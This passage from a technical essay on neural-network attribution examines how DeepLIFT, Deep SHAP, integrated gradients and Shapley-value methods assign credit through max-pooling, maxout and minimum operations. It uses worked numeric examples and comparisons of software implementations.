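That remedy is unavailable when the maximum input has the same value as it did in the reference. Suppose the reference is (a, b) = (5, 3) and the input is (0, 3). The output falls from 5 to 3, and b is now the maximum, but Δb = 0, so its multiplier would be −2/0. Only a changed, so a must account for the whole fall.

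Moving the reference value of b slightly avoids the division by zero but makes the multiplier very large. The multiplier is −2/−0.01 = 200 with a reference of (5, 3.01) and −200 with (5, 2.99). The contribution of b is still −2 in both cases, so a user who looked only at this layer might not notice the problem. It appears in the layers below, because the chain rule passes the multiplier on to them. Suppose b is the sum of two signals, p and q. If p rose by 1 and q fell by 1.01, then b fell by 0.01, and the contributions are 200 for p and −202 for q.

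These faults occur only when the output falls from y⁰ on the reference to a lower value y on the input. The winner on the input ends at y and started no higher than y⁰, so it cannot have fallen further than the output did. If it fell, the ratio Δy/Δx is at least 1. If it rose, the ratio is negative, and if it did not change, the ratio is undefined. When the output rises, the ratio lies between 0 and 1.

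### The two-winner rule

The two-winner rule keeps the 2016 rule for rises and changes it for falls. The unit that is largest on the input contributes

max(y, y⁰) − y⁰,

and the unit that is largest on the reference contributes

y − max(y, y⁰).

The two amounts add up to y − y⁰ = Δy, and at least one of them is always zero. If the output rises from its reference value, all of Δy goes to the unit with the largest value on the input, and if it falls, all of Δy goes to the unit with the largest value on the reference. If the same unit is largest on both, it receives all of Δy in either case.

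In the example, the output fell, so a contributes −2 and has a multiplier of −2/−5 = 0.4. The rule also handles the reference (5, 3), where the 2016 rule divided by zero, and again assigns the whole −2 to a.

The two main software packages, Captum and SHAP, both use this formula for max-pooling. Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. SHAP contains Deep SHAP, whose TensorFlow version is in the file *deep_tf.py*.

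#### Why its multipliers stay between 0 and 1

Whenever y changes, the unit that receives credit has a multiplier greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The proof has two cases.

Suppose first that y rises. The winner on the input, w, ends at y. It started at some value r_w, which cannot exceed y⁰, because y⁰ was the largest value on the reference. Its change, y − r_w, is therefore at least y − y⁰, which is positive. The multiplier is

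(y − y⁰)/(y − r_w),

a positive number divided by one at least as large.

Now suppose that y falls. The winner on the reference, v, started at y⁰. It ends at some value x_v, which cannot exceed y. It has therefore fallen by y⁰ − x_v, which is at least y⁰ − y, the fall in the output. The multiplier is

(y⁰ − y)/(y⁰ − x_v),

which again lies between 0 and 1. All the other units have a multiplier of 0.

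In both cases the denominator is at least as large as the change in the output, so it cannot be zero when y changes. This rule also prevents a max layer from magnifying the multipliers that pass through it under the chain rule, whereas the 2016 rule magnified them with p and q.

The ordinary gradient of a max, the segment rule and Shapley values all have the same bound, so the bound is a reason to prefer the two-winner rule to the 2016 rule, but not to these three methods.

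#### What the rule misses

The two-winner rule divides the net change in the output and leaves out input changes that offset each other. Suppose (a, b) goes from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The output is 3 both times, so neither unit gets any credit, even though the fall in a would have lowered the output to 0 if b had not risen. Shapley values and integrated gradients assign −1.5 to a and +1.5 to b, which also sum to zero.

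Credit also nearly vanishes when the two outputs are close but not equal. If the input were (0, 3.1), b would contribute 0.1, and if it were (0, 2.9), a would contribute −0.1. This could happen with shuffled DNA if a shuffled sequence contains a chance match to a motif, about as strong as the real one and in the same window. The real motif would then get almost no credit through this window with that reference. Averaging over many shuffles reduces the effect because most of them will not contain such a match.

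The main example shows a related problem. The output on the input (0, 3) comes entirely from b, and lowering b to its reference value would reduce the output to 0. Yet b scores zero, and the only credit goes to a, which is inactive on this input. The scores are defensible as an account of why y is below its reference value, but they are a poor guide to which unit determines y on this input.

Ties on the reference cause a different problem. With (5, 5) as the reference and (0, 3) as the input, the output falls by 2, and the rule allows the −2 to go to either a or b. The pooling functions in both packages pass credit to one position per window, so the result depends on how they break ties. An all-zero reference image typically produces a tie in every window of the first pooling layer. These ties affect the scores only when the output falls, because the rule credits a rise to the unit that is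 largest on the input.

The packages also differ when a unit's difference-from-reference is almost zero, which makes the division unstable. Captum then uses the gradient as the multiplier, while *deep_tf.py* uses zero. The unit's own contribution is negligible either way, but the layers below it can get different scores. In the earlier example with reference (5, 3) and input (0, 3), suppose b is the sum of p, which rose by 1, and q, which fell by 1. If y is the output being explained, Captum assigns +1 to p and −1 to q, while the SHAP code assigns zero to both.

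### The segment rule for maxout units

The same preprint contains a second rule, intended for maxout units. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs, each with its own bias, and outputs the largest. In symbols,

y = max over k of (bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ).

Shrikumar and colleagues draw a straight line from the reference activations to the actual ones and cut it into segments, so that one weighted sum is the largest throughout each segment. If segment s takes up a fraction l(s) of the line and unit i has the weight wᵢ(s) in the sum that leads there, the multiplier is

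m(xᵢ→y) = Σₛ l(s) × wᵢ(s).

Max-pooling is a special case of maxout with one weighted sum per unit. Each sum gives its own unit a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, with a bias of zero. A unit's multiplier is therefore the fraction of the line from the reference input to the actual input on which that unit is the largest.

In the example, the line passes through the points (5 − 5α, 3α), where α goes from 0 to 1. The units are equal when 5 − 5α = 3α, which gives α = 5/8. Unit a is larger for the first 5/8 of the line and b for the remaining 3/8, so their multipliers are 5/8 and 3/8. Unit a therefore contributes −5 × 5/8 = −3.125, and b contributes 3 × 3/8 = 1.125.

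Integrated gradients gives the same scores. It averages the gradient along the same line. The gradient of a max is 1 for the largest unit and 0 for the others, so each unit's average is the fraction of the line on which it is largest. The two methods agree for any single maxout unit. In a deeper network, the segment rule uses a straight line between the activations entering the max layer, whereas integrated gradients uses one between the network's inputs. Earlier nonlinearities can turn the line between inputs into a curve at the max layer, so the scores can differ.

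The preprint's two rules thus contradict each other. Treating y = max(a, b) as pooling gives 0 and −2, while treating it as maxout gives −3.125 and +1.125. Shrikumar and colleagues left both formulas out of the 2017 paper, where they treat the matter as an open question.

DeepLIFT's standard rules give the same contributions as the segment rule in this example. The maximum of two numbers can be written as b + relu(a − b), which needs only the linear rule and the Rescale rule. The difference a − b goes from 5 to −3 and the ReLU's output goes from 5 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 5/8. Unit a contributes −5 × 5/8 = −3.125. Unit b's two paths have multipliers of 1 and −5/8, which sum to 3/8, so it contributes 3 × 3/8 = 1.125.

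This does not determine the scores for larger windows. With three units, a programmer can take the larger of two and then compare it with the third, but the scores depend on which pair comes first. Suppose (a, b, c) goes from (5, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 4). Comparing a with b first gives contributions of about −2.60, 0.94 and 0.67. Comparing b with c first gives −2.78, 0 and 1.78, which matches the segment rule.

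The segment rule does not depend on order, and it never divides by a unit's difference-from-reference. But it requires finding every point on the line where a different unit becomes the largest. A window of n units has at most n − 1 such points, because a unit that stops being the largest on a straight line cannot become the largest again. Neither Captum nor the SHAP code uses this rule for pooling.

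### Shapley values for a max

Two units can switch from their reference values to their actual values in only two orders. If a switches first, the output falls from 5 to 0, and b then raises it to 3. If b switches first, the output stays at 5, and a then lowers it to 3. The effects of a are −5 and −2, which average −3.5. The effects of b are +3 and 0, which average +1.5.

Lundberg and Lee proposed using Shapley values for max-pooling and called the method Max SHAP. Going through every subset of a window with M inputs takes on the order of M × 2^M steps. They instead sort the inputs by value and calculate the probability that each one raises the maximum above the others when inputs arrive in random order, which takes on the order of M² steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 16 steps instead of 64 for a window of four inputs, and 2,500 instead of about 56 quadrillion for a window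 of 50.

They also tested the idea by asking people recruited online to divide money among three men in a story. The men were paid as a group according to the best score any of them achieved. The first answered five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so the group earned $5.

With zero as everyone's reference, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they share it equally, and only the first could have earned the last dollar. The segment rule and the rules that credit only a winner give all $5 to the first man. Lundberg and Lee summarised the 52 responses by the most common division, and report that people agreed much more strongly with the Shapley values than with the other methods they compared.

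The study shows which division people find natural when they understand the game. It is weaker evidence about how to divide credit in a pooling layer, where fairness is not a consideration. A division of 5, 0 and 0 is reasonable if a user wants to know which activation the network passed on, but 3, 2 and 0 is more informative if the user wants to know which activations could have produced much of the same output.

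Lundberg and Lee present the result as progress on DeepLIFT's open problem with max-pooling, but the software's pooling code, in *deep_tf.py*, applies the two-winner rule instead, which would give the first man all $5. According to the notes to kundajelab's software, the paper's rule "does not scale well". Even M² steps can be slow, because a network has many pooling windows and Deep SHAP repeats the calculation for every reference.

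Both packages still use Shapley values elsewhere in their code, for an operation that takes the larger of two separate signals at each position. The same four numbers therefore produce different scores depending on how the programmer wrote the network. Captum gives −2 and 0 when a and b are in one pooling window, but −3.5 and +1.5 when they are two separate signals.

### When the gradient rule is exact

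The gradient rule's error has a simple formula. The rule credits only w, the winner on the input, with its full change, y − r_w. The correct total is y − y⁰. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = (y − r_w) − (y − y⁰) = y⁰ − r_w.

The error is the largest unit's value on the reference minus w's value there. It is never negative, so within one window the gradient rule's total is either correct or too high. In the main example, y⁰ is 5 and b was 0 on the reference, so the total is too high by 5.

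The error is zero exactly when the unit that wins on the input also has the largest activation on the reference, or ties for largest. There is generally no way to guarantee this in advance, because the winner changes from one input to another. But if every unit in the window has the same reference activation, they all tie for largest, and the rule satisfies summation-to-delta whichever unit wins.

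Many common references produce equal activations within each window of the first pooling layer. A convolutional layer detects a pattern by applying the same weights at every position, and each pooling window compares activations for one pattern at neighbouring positions. If the reference is a single colour throughout, or has the same letter frequencies at every position, these activations are the same everywhere. Positions near the edge can be an exception, because networks often pad the border with zeros. An all-zero reference avoids this exception because the padding matches the rest of the input.

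With such a reference, the gradient rule gets the total right and also gives the largest unit the same multiplier as the segment rule and the 2016 rule. Let r be the common reference activation. Along the straight line, unit i has the value r + α(xᵢ − r), so the unit that is largest at the end is the largest for every α > 0. The segment rule therefore gives it a multiplier of 1, as the gradient rule does. The 2016 rule also gives it 1, because the unit's change equals the output's change. Shapley values can still differ, as they did for the three men.

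Four more cases show where the rules agree and where they part. Each entry gives the contributions of a and b:

| Reference → input | Δy | Gradient rule | 2016 pooling rule | Two-winner rule | Segment rule | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (5, 4) | +5 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 2 |
| (5, 5) → (0, 3) | −2 | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 or 0, −2 | 0, −2 | −1, −1 |
| (5, 3) → (0, 3) | −2 | 0, 0 | undefined | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
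| (3, 0) → (0, 3) | 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |

The gradient rule gives the correct total in the first two rows, where the reference is uniform. In the second row it is arguably better than the two-winner rule, because it does not depend on how the software breaks a tie. The gradient rule's total is wrong in the last two rows, where the reference varies within the window.

The preprint's DNA experiment could not have revealed the faults in its pooling rule. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200-letter sequences containing both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. The network had a convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer with windows 50 positions wide and two dense layers. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. The reference input was all zeros, which put every convolutional unit at its bias value, so all values within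 each pooling window were equal. With this reference, the pooling rule could only do what the gradient rule would have done.

Shuffled sequences, blurred photographs and samples from the training data do not offer this protection, because their activations vary from position to position. Suppose the reference activations in a window all differ and are unrelated to which unit has the largest activation on the input. The same unit would then be the maximum on both the input and the reference one time in four for a window of four units, and one time in 50 for a window of 50.

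The gradient rule's errors can be frequent but small. Suppose a window's activations are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.1 on a shuffled reference sequence, and the second unit reaches 6 on the real sequence because a motif is there. The correct total is 5.8 and the gradient rule gives 6, an error of about 3 per cent. The error is large only when one unit in the window responds strongly to the reference and a different unit has the highest activation on the input. Each window's error is then scaled by the multiplier from that window to the network's output, which may be negative, so errors from different windows can add up or cancel.

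### What the software authors found in practice

The notes to kundajelab's software compare two other implementations of DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, uses the gradient rule for max-pooling. DeepSHAP, the SHAP package's implementation, uses the two-winner rule, which guarantees summation-to-delta for max-pooling. According to the notes, DeepExplain will probably violate summation-to-delta when the reference is not uniform, but this "has not been a salient problem for us in practice".

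The remark is somewhat credible because the group regularly uses shuffled DNA as a reference, and the problem should arise with such references. It would make sense if shuffled sequences seldom activate the motif detectors strongly, as in the example with the 3 per cent error. But the notes contain no measurements, and the errors could be much larger with a reference that has strong patterns of its own, such as a real photograph.

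The notes recommend DeepExplain when there are many inputs to explain and few references, because it can process many inputs at once. It also suits max-pooling when the reference is uniform, because its gradient rule is then exact for the window. For shuffled or sampled references, the notes recommend DeepSHAP, mainly because it can create new references for each input and average over many of them. DeepSHAP's pooling rule also keeps the total credit correct, though a correct total doesn't show whether the credit went to the right unit.

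## What happens when a network has several max-pooling layers

Image networks often have several max-pooling layers. VGG16, a common design, has five, with convolutions between them. In such a network, DeepLIFT's scores can add up correctly but still be assigned to the wrong features.

The sum is easier to guarantee, because the chain rule preserves summation-to-delta whenever every layer's rule satisfies it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proves this for any series of models that feed into each other, such as a neural network followed by decision trees. The formula divides a unit's credit by its difference-from-reference, and uses zero when that difference is zero, so the proof works only if unchanged units receive no credit. The two-winner rule, the segment rule and Shapley values all meet this condition. The 2016 pooling rule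 can break it, because it sometimes has to credit a window's whole change to a unit that has not changed.

The proof does not determine which units get the credit. It would also hold for a rule that gave each window's whole change to an arbitrary unit, as long as that unit had changed.

### A two-stage example

Suppose four units feed two small windows, and a third max compares the results:

p = max(a, b), q = max(c, d), y = max(p, 2q).

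The factor of 2 is a weight between the two stages.

| Unit | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| p | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The output falls by 1. These are the contributions under seven methods, rounded to two decimals:

| Method | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
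| Gradient rule | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2016 pooling rule | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two-winner rule | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Segment rule at each max | −2.34 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | −2.78 | 0 | 1.78 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values at each max | −2.63 | 1.13 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Shapley values of the whole network | −2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −1 |

The gradient rule follows the winners on the input, from y to q to c. The multiplier along this path is 2 and c rose by 2, so c receives 4. That is 5 too high, and the excess comes from two of the windows. At the top, the largest reference value was 5 but the winner, 2q, started at 2, which gives an error of 3. In the lower window, q started at 1 but c started at 0. That error of 1 doubles on its way to y. The window for p has an error of 5, but its multiplier to the output is 0, so the error never reaches the total.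 In general, the gradient rule's error for a whole network is the sum over all windows of

(multiplier from the window to the output) × (largest reference value − the winner's reference value),

provided that all the other layers satisfy summation-to-delta.

The 2016 pooling rule follows the same path but changes the multipliers to −1 from q to y and 0.5 from c to q. The total is now correct, but c gets a negative score even though its increase kept the output higher than it would otherwise have been.

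The two-winner rule assigns a fall in y to the unit that was largest on the reference, p. It assigns the fall in p to a for the same reason, so a receives the whole −1. The unit q gets a multiplier of zero, so the units below it get no credit either. Yet c determines the output on this input. If c had stayed at 0, y would have been 3 instead of 4.

Integrated gradients moves all four units in a straight line from the reference to the input. Unit a determines y for the first 5/9 of the line and c for the remaining 4/9. The scores are therefore −5 × 5/9 = −25/9 for a and 2 × 2 × 4/9 = 16/9 for c. Unit b exceeds a only after 5/8 of the line, when 2c is already larger than both, so b's score is 0.

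The segment rule gives b a score of 0.84 because it treats each max separately. At the top max, it treats p as moving straight from 5 to 3. Along the actual line between the inputs, p falls to 1.875 and then climbs back to 3, and y depends on c throughout that climb. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer, and states that the two should give similar results when there are few layers. In this example, two stages of max-pooling are enough to make their results differ. Sarpong and Commey limit their own comparison of the two methods to linear layers and monotone one-input nonlinearities, which excludes max-pooling.

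Unit b has a Shapley value of 1/3 because the calculation also includes mixtures of the reference and the input. If a and d have switched to their actual values but c has not, switching b raises y from 0 to 3. Unit d scores −1/6 because y falls from 2 to 0 when a switches first and d second.

Computing Shapley values at each max and multiplying them back gives different numbers, because this evaluates the top max only with p at 5 or 3, while p can also be 0 when a has switched and b has not. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that the chain rule does not generally hold for Shapley values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* likewise calls passing nonlinear credit back linearly "clearly an approximation", but accepts it in return for speed and a correct total.

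Integrated gradients and whole-network Shapley values both attribute a decrease in the output to a and an increase to c. Only the Shapley values credit b, which never determines y on the straight line but would have kept it at 3 without c. Which method to use depends on whether the user wants to credit such a backup.

### The same function wired in two ways

The difference between local and whole-network Shapley values also makes the scores depend on how a programmer writes the network. For example, a network might output the largest of three inputs, with a reference of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (2, 2, 2). If it uses a single window, max(a, b, c), each input has a Shapley value of 2/3. The nested version, max(max(a, b), c), always has the same output, but calculating Shapley values locally splits the 2 equally between c and the inner max, then splits the inner max's 1 equally between a and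 b. This gives a and b scores of 0.5 each and c a score of 1.

The three inputs play identical roles, so Shapley values for the whole function treat them equally. Each local calculation also treats its own inputs equally, but combining the calculations does not preserve this symmetry. The two methods also differ when the inputs are not tied. At (3, 2, 1), the single window gives about 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, while the nested version gives 1.67, 0.83 and 0.5.

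Attributions can also differ between real designs that compute the same function. Two max-pooling layers with windows of two, one directly after the other, compute the same function as one layer with windows of four. With a zero reference and an input of (2, 2, 2, 0), local Shapley values are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0 for the single layer, but 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0 for the pair.

This is an example of the objection to DeepLIFT that Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated with networks like A and B. They require *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. With pooling, the programmer may be the one who chooses between the two networks, and the difference in scores doesn't come from anything the network learned.

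One reply is that the scores explain how the network computes its output as well as what function it computes. A researcher studying an intermediate unit's contribution needs scores for that unit, and those scores have no meaning for a network without it. The reply is weaker for someone who only wants to know which pixels mattered, because they don't care how the pooling was coded.

Chen and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance. They suggest using it to debug models or to find scientific leads to study further, especially when the model is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they think it may be better to choose a method with stronger guarantees and run it to completion, or to use a directly interpretable model.

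The two-winner rule avoids the problem when one max feeds directly into another. If the final output rises, the winning inner max must also rise, because it starts no higher than the old output and ends at the new one, so both steps assign the change to the winner on the input. If the output falls, both steps assign it to the winner on the reference by the same reasoning. Apart from ties, the same unit receives the whole change however the maxima are nested. At (3, 2, 1), for example, a gets 3 in either version.

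But the protection is limited because convolutions and ReLUs usually separate the pooling layers, and differences like the one between networks A and B can arise in those layers. The TensorFlow version of the SHAP package also uses local Shapley values when a programmer writes the maximum of two separate signals, so its scores for a nested maximum written that way depend on the wiring.

### Uniform references in deeper layers

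The gradient rule gives the correct total for a window whose units all have the same reference activation. If the reference input is the same at every position, the total can be correct in every pooling layer.

Suppose each channel of a layer, meaning the activations for one learned pattern, has the same value at every position. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so each channel of its output is uniform too. A ReLU keeps the channels uniform because it applies the same function everywhere, and max-pooling does so because the maximum of equal values is that value. The next convolution therefore also receives uniform channels, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. On the reference, all the values in any pooling window are therefore equal, so every term in the error formula is zero.

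Padding breaks the pattern at the borders. Suppose all the reference activations in a layer are 1 and a convolution adds up three neighbouring positions, with zeros beyond the edge. Its output is 3 in the interior but 2 at each end, so the first two-unit pooling window has reference values of 2 and 3. If the first unit has the larger value on the actual input, the gradient rule's total for the window is too high by 1.

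An all-zero image avoids this border effect only in the first convolution. The biases in that layer usually make some activations positive, so the input to the second convolution differs from the zero padding around it. The disturbance spreads inwards by one position with each 3-by-3 convolution, and pooling halves its width, rounding up.

VGG16's convolutions come in blocks of two, two, three, three and three, with a pooling layer after each block. On images of 224 by 224 pixels with an all-zero reference, the disturbed band is 1 position wide before the first pooling layer, 3 before the second, 5 before the third and 6 before the fourth and fifth. The map entering the fifth pooling layer is 14 positions wide, so only the central 2 by 2 positions, which form one of that layer's 49 windows, are certain to be undisturbed. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, the disturbance covers the entire map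 by the fourth block.

The guarantee no longer applies to disturbed windows, but these windows do not always produce errors. The unit with the largest value on the input may also have the largest value on the reference, and the differences caused by padding may be small. The guarantee does apply throughout a network whose convolutions use no padding, as in some DNA models, if the reference has the same letter frequencies at every position. It does not apply at any depth if the reference is shuffled DNA.

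As with a single layer, uniformity guarantees only the total. The ties that the two-winner rule must break when an output falls can occur in any pooling layer.

### Experiments on deeper networks

The 2016 preprint applied DeepLIFT to a network with the VGG16 design. Shrikumar and colleagues trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and used a reference of all zeros after preprocessing. They compared DeepLIFT's maps by eye with those from gradients and from gradient × input, and judged DeepLIFT's maps better. They did not measure the scores' total or check individual scores against a known answer. With the standard padding, the zero reference would not have guaranteed uniform windows in the last two pooling layers, so the faults in the 2016 pooling rule could have affected the maps.

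The main DeepLIFT experiments of 2017 did not use max-pooling. Lundberg and Lee reused the digit network from those experiments to test whether scores closer to Shapley values work better. They erased up to a fifth of the pixels in 20 images of an 8 to make the network classify them as a 3, and the version closer to Shapley values did better. Because the network had no max-pooling, this result supports better rules only for other nonlinearities. Their direct evidence for using Shapley values in a max is the story about three men sharing a prize.

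In their 2019 paper, Ancona and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a network with two max-pooling layers. They trained LeNet-5 to recognise handwritten digits. This small network has two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and three dense layers. For 50 test images, they estimated each pixel's Shapley value by random sampling until the estimates settled, which took about 6 million network evaluations and four hours. They then compared several faster methods, including DeepLIFT, with these estimates, measuring the size of the errors and how closely the pixel rankings agreed.

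Both versions of DeepLIFT were clearly less accurate than the paper's own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). A similar gap appeared in two other experiments without max-pooling, one with a fully connected network for Parkinson's disease and one with a DNA network that used average pooling. The gap on digits could therefore come largely from the ReLUs, and the digit experiment does not isolate the effect of the pooling layers.

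The researchers also used a zero reference, which tends to suit the gradient rule. They left out Deep SHAP, reasoning that it equals DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule when the reference is fixed at zero. With max-pooling, the two methods can still differ where a window falls below its reference value or where padding disturbs the reference. Shuffled or sampled references would have tested the pooling rules more rigorously.

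*When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that many methods that modify backpropagation produce scores that hardly depend on a network's later layers, because the scores converge to the same pattern as they pass back through many layers. DeepLIFT's scores did not converge in this way. The paper attributes this to the linear rule's separate treatment of positive and negative changes, and a version of DeepLIFT without that separation did converge. This is evidence that DeepLIFT's scores respond to the whole network, though a score that depends on every layer can still go to the wrong unit in a pooling window.

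None of these experiments reports how far the sum of the scores is from the correct total in a network with several max-pooling layers, or how often each pooling rule credits the wrong unit. In its software notes, kundajelab says only that errors in the total have not been a noticeable problem in the group's experience. Researchers still rely on the method. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), for example, uses Deep SHAP to find faulty neurons throughout a network, and lists max-pooling among the components it handles in a single backward pass.

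### Replacing max-pooling

The simplest remedy is to design the network without max-pooling. Average pooling and convolution with a larger step are both weighted sums, so the linear rule covers them exactly. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that larger steps did not reduce accuracy, and their network classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly.

Both replacements have side effects. In a window of 50 positions, if a strong motif match activates one position at 6 and the rest are at 0, max-pooling passes on 6 and average pooling passes on 0.12. A convolution with a step as wide as its filter applies only one weight to each position. With weights of 1 and 3 and a step of two, a uniform input gets scores that alternate between low and high. These scores describe the layer correctly, but they can look like noise in an image. The network also still contains ReLUs,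 so the placement of credit remains approximate. Making either replacement in a trained network changes the function being explained.

Designers can also keep max-pooling but change where it occurs. Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, compared DNA networks that had one convolution and a pooling window of 24 with networks that had two convolutions and windows of 4 and 6, which reduce the sequence to the same length. Some versions had recurrent or attention layers on top. With ReLUs, the networks with the large window learned complete motifs in their first layer. Small windows preserve more information about position, so the networks that used them could learn motif fragments first and assemble them in later layers.

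In a second task, the researchers planted known motifs in simulated sequences and checked whether gradient × input scores identified them. When they replaced the first layer's ReLU with an exponential function, accuracy and score quality improved markedly in the networks with small windows but only slightly in those with the large window. Ghotra and colleagues attribute the better scores to clearer motifs in the first layer.

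Their results favour one large pooling layer, or an exponential first layer, in DNA networks that people intend to interpret. But they did not test DeepLIFT, and the two designs differed in the number of convolutions as well as the pooling, so the improvement may come from what the networks learned rather than from passing credit through fewer maxima.

### Scoring a later layer

The user can stop DeepLIFT's backward pass before it reaches the input. According to kundajelab's notes, scoring a higher convolutional layer instead of the pixels may give better results on some image tasks. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses DeepLIFT to score the last convolutional layer, which researchers usually choose as a compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail.

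In the two-stage example, this means scoring p and q instead of the four units below them. The segment rule, integrated gradients and Shapley values now all give −1.5 to p and 0.5 to q, because only one max with two inputs remains. The two-winner rule still differs, giving −1 to p and 0 to q, and the gradient rule's total is still wrong. The remedy therefore removes only the errors from the layers the user skips.

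It also loses detail. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14 by 14 positions, or 196 locations in place of 50,176 pixels. A map of that size can show which part of a photograph mattered, but not which edge. It would usually be too coarse for DNA, where the question is often which individual letters matter.

### Smoothing the maximum

Another idea is to divide the credit in a window more gradually. A question on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes code for a pooling layer that passes gradients back in proportion to the activations. The poster wanted less noisy attributions for particular image positions, but found the layer very slow and prone to running out of memory.

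Sharing in proportion to activation also breaks summation-to-delta. In a window with activations of 5 and 4 and a reference of zero, the multipliers would be 5/9 and 4/9. The contributions would be about 2.78 and 1.78, which add up to 4.56 instead of 5.

A smooth approximation to the max that DeepLIFT can already handle avoids this fault. For two inputs, it is log(exp(a) + exp(b)), which is slightly larger than max(a, b). The linear rule covers the sum, and the Rescale rule covers the exponentials and the logarithm. When (a, b) goes from (5, 0) to (0, 3), the output falls from 5.01 to 3.05. The contributions are about −2.25 for a and 0.29 for b, which add up to the change of −1.96.

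If we multiply the inputs by a large number β before taking the exponentials and divide the logarithm by β afterwards, the function approaches the true maximum, and the contributions approach −2 and 0, the scores from the two-winner rule. As β grows, the largest exponential on the reference or the input outweighs all the others, so one unit receives nearly all the credit. The two-winner rule is therefore the limit of DeepLIFT's ordinary rules applied to this smooth maximum. A smaller β spreads the credit across more units but changes the network's output, so the scores explain a slightly different network.

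### Better approximations of Shapley values

Other remedies are meant to produce Shapley values, either for each window or for the whole network. *DeepCSHAP* (2024) computes them for one max-pooling window at a time, in networks whose activations are complex numbers. The method sorts the window's values and multiplies them by weights that depend only on the window's size, so the software can compute the weights once per layer. This reduces the computation for each window but does not fix the errors that arise when local Shapley values are multiplied together, as in the nested maximum.

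Chen and colleagues accept those errors for the sake of speed. They tested their method on a convolutional network that extracted features from handwritten digits and passed them to a set of decision trees. Removing the 10 per cent of pixels that their method ranked highest changed the prediction about as much as removing those ranked highest by a much slower method that samples Shapley values. This suggests that approximate credit can be good enough to find influential pixels. But the test covers the whole pipeline, so it cannot show how well any pooling rule works.

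DASP does not use the chain rule. To score a pixel, it estimates how much the output would change, on average, if that pixel joined a random group of k others, and then averages over different values of k. It describes each unit's activation across all the groups by a mean and a variance and passes these forward through the network, which avoids running the network on each possible group. At a max-pooling layer, it approximates the distribution of the largest activation by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

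The formula for this step assumes that the units in a window vary independently. This assumption can fail because neighbouring units in a convolutional layer often respond to overlapping pixels. For two units with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average maximum is about 0.56 if they are independent, but 0 if they always have the same value. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee exact Shapley values, though it came closer to them than DeepLIFT did in all three of their experiments, including the one with max-pooling.

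The extra accuracy takes much more computation. For a digit with 784 pixels, trying ten group sizes takes at least 7,840 evaluations of the network, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass for each reference. DASP as published also sets absent features to zero, so it would have to be adapted before it could use shuffled DNA as a reference. In their 2022 survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to adapt DASP to arbitrary references.

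*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) instead changes the network, building it from modules with only a few inputs each, so calculating a module's exact Shapley values takes little compute. Each layer's explanation becomes the next layer's input, and the scores add up to the right total by design. Like replacing max-pooling, this change must be made before training, so the approach cannot explain an existing network such as VGG16.

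## Gates, products and minimum operations

A network can compute the minimum of two inputs with weighted sums and a single ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − relu(i₁ − i₂).

DeepLIFT's standard rules cover every step, so the contributions add up to the correct total. But Shrikumar and colleagues use this small network to show that the Rescale rule can assign zero contribution to an input that matters. The example is relevant in practice because a network that requires two things at once, such as two DNA motifs in the same sequence, computes something close to a minimum.

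### Why the Rescale rule credits only the smaller input

Take the input (5, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so that the minimum rises from 0 to 3.

1. The difference i₁ − i₂ goes from 0 to 2. Under the linear rule, i₁ contributes 5 to it and i₂ contributes −3.
2. The ReLU's output also goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1 and the contributions stay at 5 and −3.
3. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁. The contribution of i₁ is therefore 5 − 5 = 0, and that of i₂ is 0 − (−3) = 3.

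The smaller input also gets the entire contribution at (3, 5). The difference i₁ − i₂ is −2, so the ReLU stays at 0 and its multiplier is 0. Nothing cancels the contribution from i₁ along the direct path, so i₁ keeps all 3.

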